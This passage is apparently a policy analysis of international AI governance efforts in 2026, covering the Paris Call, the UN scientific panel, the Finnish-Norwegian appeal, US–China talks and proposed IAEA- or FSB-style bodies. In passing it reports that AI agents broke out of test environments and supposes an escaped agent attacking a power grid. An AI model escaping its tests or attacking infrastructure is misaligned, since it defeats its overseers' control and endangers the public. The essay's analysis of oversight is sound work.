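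The G7 discussed AI again at Evian in June 2026. President Macron urged the members to work together on regulating advanced AI, and Sam Altman told them countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). On 9 November, Macron held a remote meeting of leaders and executives to launch a new text, which the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes as a shared commitment to AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

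Press reports differ on who signed. The Canadian prime minister's office listed six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society groups, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Global News also counted Japan. The prime ministers of Japan and Britain, Sanae Takaichi and Andy Burnham, took part in the meeting, but neither country is on the Canadian list.

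The companies promised to disclose known risks, allow some independent testing and have ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that evaluations should cover both malicious use and loss of control. Non-sensitive results would go into a public repository in a standard format so that people can compare models. Governments and companies would also warn each other about serious cyber incidents and failures of control.

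The governments stressed the need for legal frameworks that give developers certainty and protect citizens if AI causes large-scale damage. France, Finland and the Netherlands are already covered by the EU's AI Act. Canada has the most left to do, as it has had no AI bill since its last one lapsed in January 2025.

The Call sets no timetable and no penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents, but that it would not work without regulators to follow up. BetaKit points out that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not join. Outsiders can still check the promise of a repository by seeing whether it contains comparable results from OpenAI and Anthropic in a year.

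### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI on 21 March 2024, without a vote. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. The resolution encouraged governments to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and to help poorer countries benefit from it, but did not cover military uses. That July, the United States supported a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity.

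In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised to set up a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI. Advisers to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had just considered a stronger body, an international AI agency, and recommended against creating one yet. They thought states might need an institution with monitoring and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

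The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had written the UN's first AI resolution less than two years earlier, voted against, as did Paraguay.

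Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. When it was released, Guterres encouraged experts from frontier developers and testing institutes to work with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The panel needs their help because it cannot require a company to share anything.

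The Global Dialogue has even less power. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026, and a second is due in New York in 2027. The Assembly asked the first meeting's two co-chairs to write a summary, so no government had to agree to anything. This makes the Dialogue easy for countries to join, even those with no frontier developer, but also easy to ignore.

The Security Council is the UN body that can impose binding sanctions, though any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them. Altman and Dario Amodei briefed it on AI on 23 September 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." In IPS Journal, a former OECD chief of staff complains that Bengio was the only speaker who represented neither a country nor industry. No women spoke, nor did anyone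 from civil society. The discussion also left out jobs and inequality, partly because the Council's mandate is limited to peace and security. Many members worried about intruding on other UN agencies' work.

### Finland and Norway propose an institution

Two days before that briefing, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had published an appeal in New York. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 people representing 20 countries, because two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission. Many reports said that 22 countries supported the appeal. The 20 countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

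The leaders wanted companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

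The first request only partly addresses the problem that prompted it. The leaders cited break-ins like those of that summer, which happened during tests, so evaluators who could spot an insecure test environment might have helped more than another check before release. The appeal also addresses this demand to companies, but only a government can make a test "mandatory" in any useful sense.

The third request is more ambitious but leaves most of the design open. For example, if one threshold were a model's ability to create its own successor without human help, the new institution would call governments to a meeting once a company built such a model. The appeal does not specify whether the governments could then order the company to stop. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal does not define the thresholds either.

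In Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. OpenAI's leaders had proposed something similar for superintelligence in May 2023. Stubb also preferred an IAEA-like body within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody rejected the idea just because the UN was involved. DCNews, relaying Politico, took this as a reference to Trump in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Støre hoped the G7, and the G20 under Britain's presidency in 2027, would take up the subject, because those groups are smaller.

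The United States, China, Britain, France and Russia, the five countries that can veto a UN Security Council resolution, were not among the first signatories. The United States and China also had the most advanced AI developers.

### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments confirmed the agreement, though it was narrow and neither country had wanted to give that decision to a machine.

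Trump and Xi went further at their Washington summit in September 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. According to the White House, both leaders also agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but China's state news agency was still writing "artificial intelligence" in November.

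The channel could matter in a case like the summer's break-ins. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate attack by the US government. A quick message explaining the accident could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it. But Washington would first have to know what had happened, and the European Commission found that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that neither side had specified which incidents the channel would cover or what a notification would contain.

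Trump refused to slow down American development or to share much with China. He told reporters that the United States led by at least a year and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This is a reasonable objection to sharing model designs, but warning another country about an escaped agent reveals much less.

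The next meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Bessent's main announcement after the meeting, made to CNBC, was that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both this statement and a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

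If both governments accept Bessent's version, the commitment would be much broader than the Lima promise on nuclear weapons, but also vaguer. A human could "take part" by approving each target or only by launching a swarm of drones, and the word "major" is open to interpretation. Both countries had declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain in February 2026, so there was reason to wait for a written text.

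Neither side gave way on chips. Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the American rule on rented computing power, published three days before the meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes warm gestures between the leaders and large unresolved disputes over technology.

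Trump also ruled out a wider agreement. He told the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that day that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

Xi has publicly taken the opposite position. At the previous year's summit he promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which could set rules and might have its headquarters in Shanghai, as Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported. China has less to lose from such a body than the United States, because it is behind in frontier AI and would probably have more influence in an organisation it hosted. But China did not sign the Finnish-Norwegian appeal or the Paris Call, so it has so far mostly supported its own proposals for global rules.

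### Canada's board and the EU's renewed push

Canada has proposed a technology stability board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. Prime Minister Mark Carney chaired the financial board from 2011 to 2018. In the open letter that Uuk summarises, three policy groups asked EU leaders to support his idea.

The proposal became more urgent in late November 2026, after an apparent attack on Canadian government systems, which the government described as AI-enabled, affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. On 3 December the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canada wanted to set something up "very quickly". When asked whether the board would definitely exist, he said only that Canada was working with its allies (Global News, 2026).

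The EU has also renewed its efforts to negotiate a global pact. The Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, reported that Brussels hoped Trump's losses in the midterm elections would make agreement easier. Ursula von der Leyen wanted to discuss global governance with the new Congress, and Henna Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

A Democratic Congress can give the European Union only limited help with a pact. The president negotiates treaties, and the Senate can approve one only by a two-thirds majority, which is 67 votes if every senator is present. Democrats will have 56. Congress could pass a domestic law similar to Europe's, which might achieve much of what a pact would, but Trump could veto it.

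### Nuclear inspectors, climate scientists and bank regulators

Most of these proposals are modeled on an existing institution, and their success would depend on whether AI shares the features that made that institution work.

The IAEA can inspect nuclear programmes because bombs need scarce physical materials. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with actual stocks and install cameras and seals. The agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so it knows roughly how much missing material should cause alarm. Countries accept these inspections partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology in return.

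Belfield argues that advanced chips could play the role in AI regulation that plutonium plays in nuclear regulation. Chip supply is even more concentrated, as many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, whereas each of the controlled dual-use goods in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59. Under Belfield's plan, an international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier developers, and countries without certified rules could not import the best chips. Inspectors could also look for undeclared training runs by sending mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre, since a late answer might mean that the chip was busy with one.

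Inspectors would be able to find large training runs by counting chips, as long as frontier models continue to need such runs. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken the case for this approach. Finished models are harder to control. Stored at one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors cannot recover every copy of a model after someone publishes or steals it.

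The political differences are larger still. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries, including the United States and China, keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects only the sites they volunteer. A similar exemption for AI would leave out most of the world's frontier developers, so the United States would have to accept inspectors, which Trump has effectively ruled out by opposing all international regulation. China would have to accept them in exchange for chips it is learning to make at home.

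The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is easier to copy because it does not inspect anyone. Governments created it in 1988, and its first report, in 1990, helped prepare the UN climate treaty of 1992. Its influence comes from published evidence, long records of physical measurements, and governments' approval of its summaries, which makes it harder for them to dismiss the conclusions.

AI science lacks most of this. Companies hold much of the best evidence about their own models and don't have to publish it. The climate panel takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment, while a report on AI can be out of date within months. The UN's AI panel can work faster by producing short briefs, but the American vote against it shows that it lacks the broad government backing the climate panel has. There is also no treaty negotiation for its findings to inform.

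The Financial Stability Board is the most practical model for an international AI body. The G20 set it up in 2009, after the financial crisis, without a treaty. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 25 jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the EU. Its recommendations are not binding, but its members can enforce them at home. Each year it lists the banks whose failure would endanger the financial system, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital.

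A technology stability board could work in a similar way. It might list the most important AI developers and recommend that they all report serious incidents within 72 hours. The EU's AI Office has some power to enforce such a rule, and American states could write it into law, but Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart could only ask developers to comply. The former OECD official argues in IPS Journal that a related body, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, works because its members have similar responsibilities, whereas few countries have an AI ministry, and those that exist cannot investigate or punish companies.

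The financial board was also set up after a crisis that had cost nearly all its members a great deal of money. The AI incidents of 2026 did far less damage, and the United States, which has the most control over frontier developers, sees little reason to accept outside supervision. A board without the United States could still share warnings and compare test results, but would have trouble influencing a company that operates mainly under American law.

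The IPS article suggests that a smaller group of countries could still adopt the review process used under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. Experts assess how well each country follows the rules, and the members approve the assessment by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block criticism of itself. The convention also accepts different national laws if they achieve comparable results. This flexibility would suit governments such as Japan's, since Takaichi stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.
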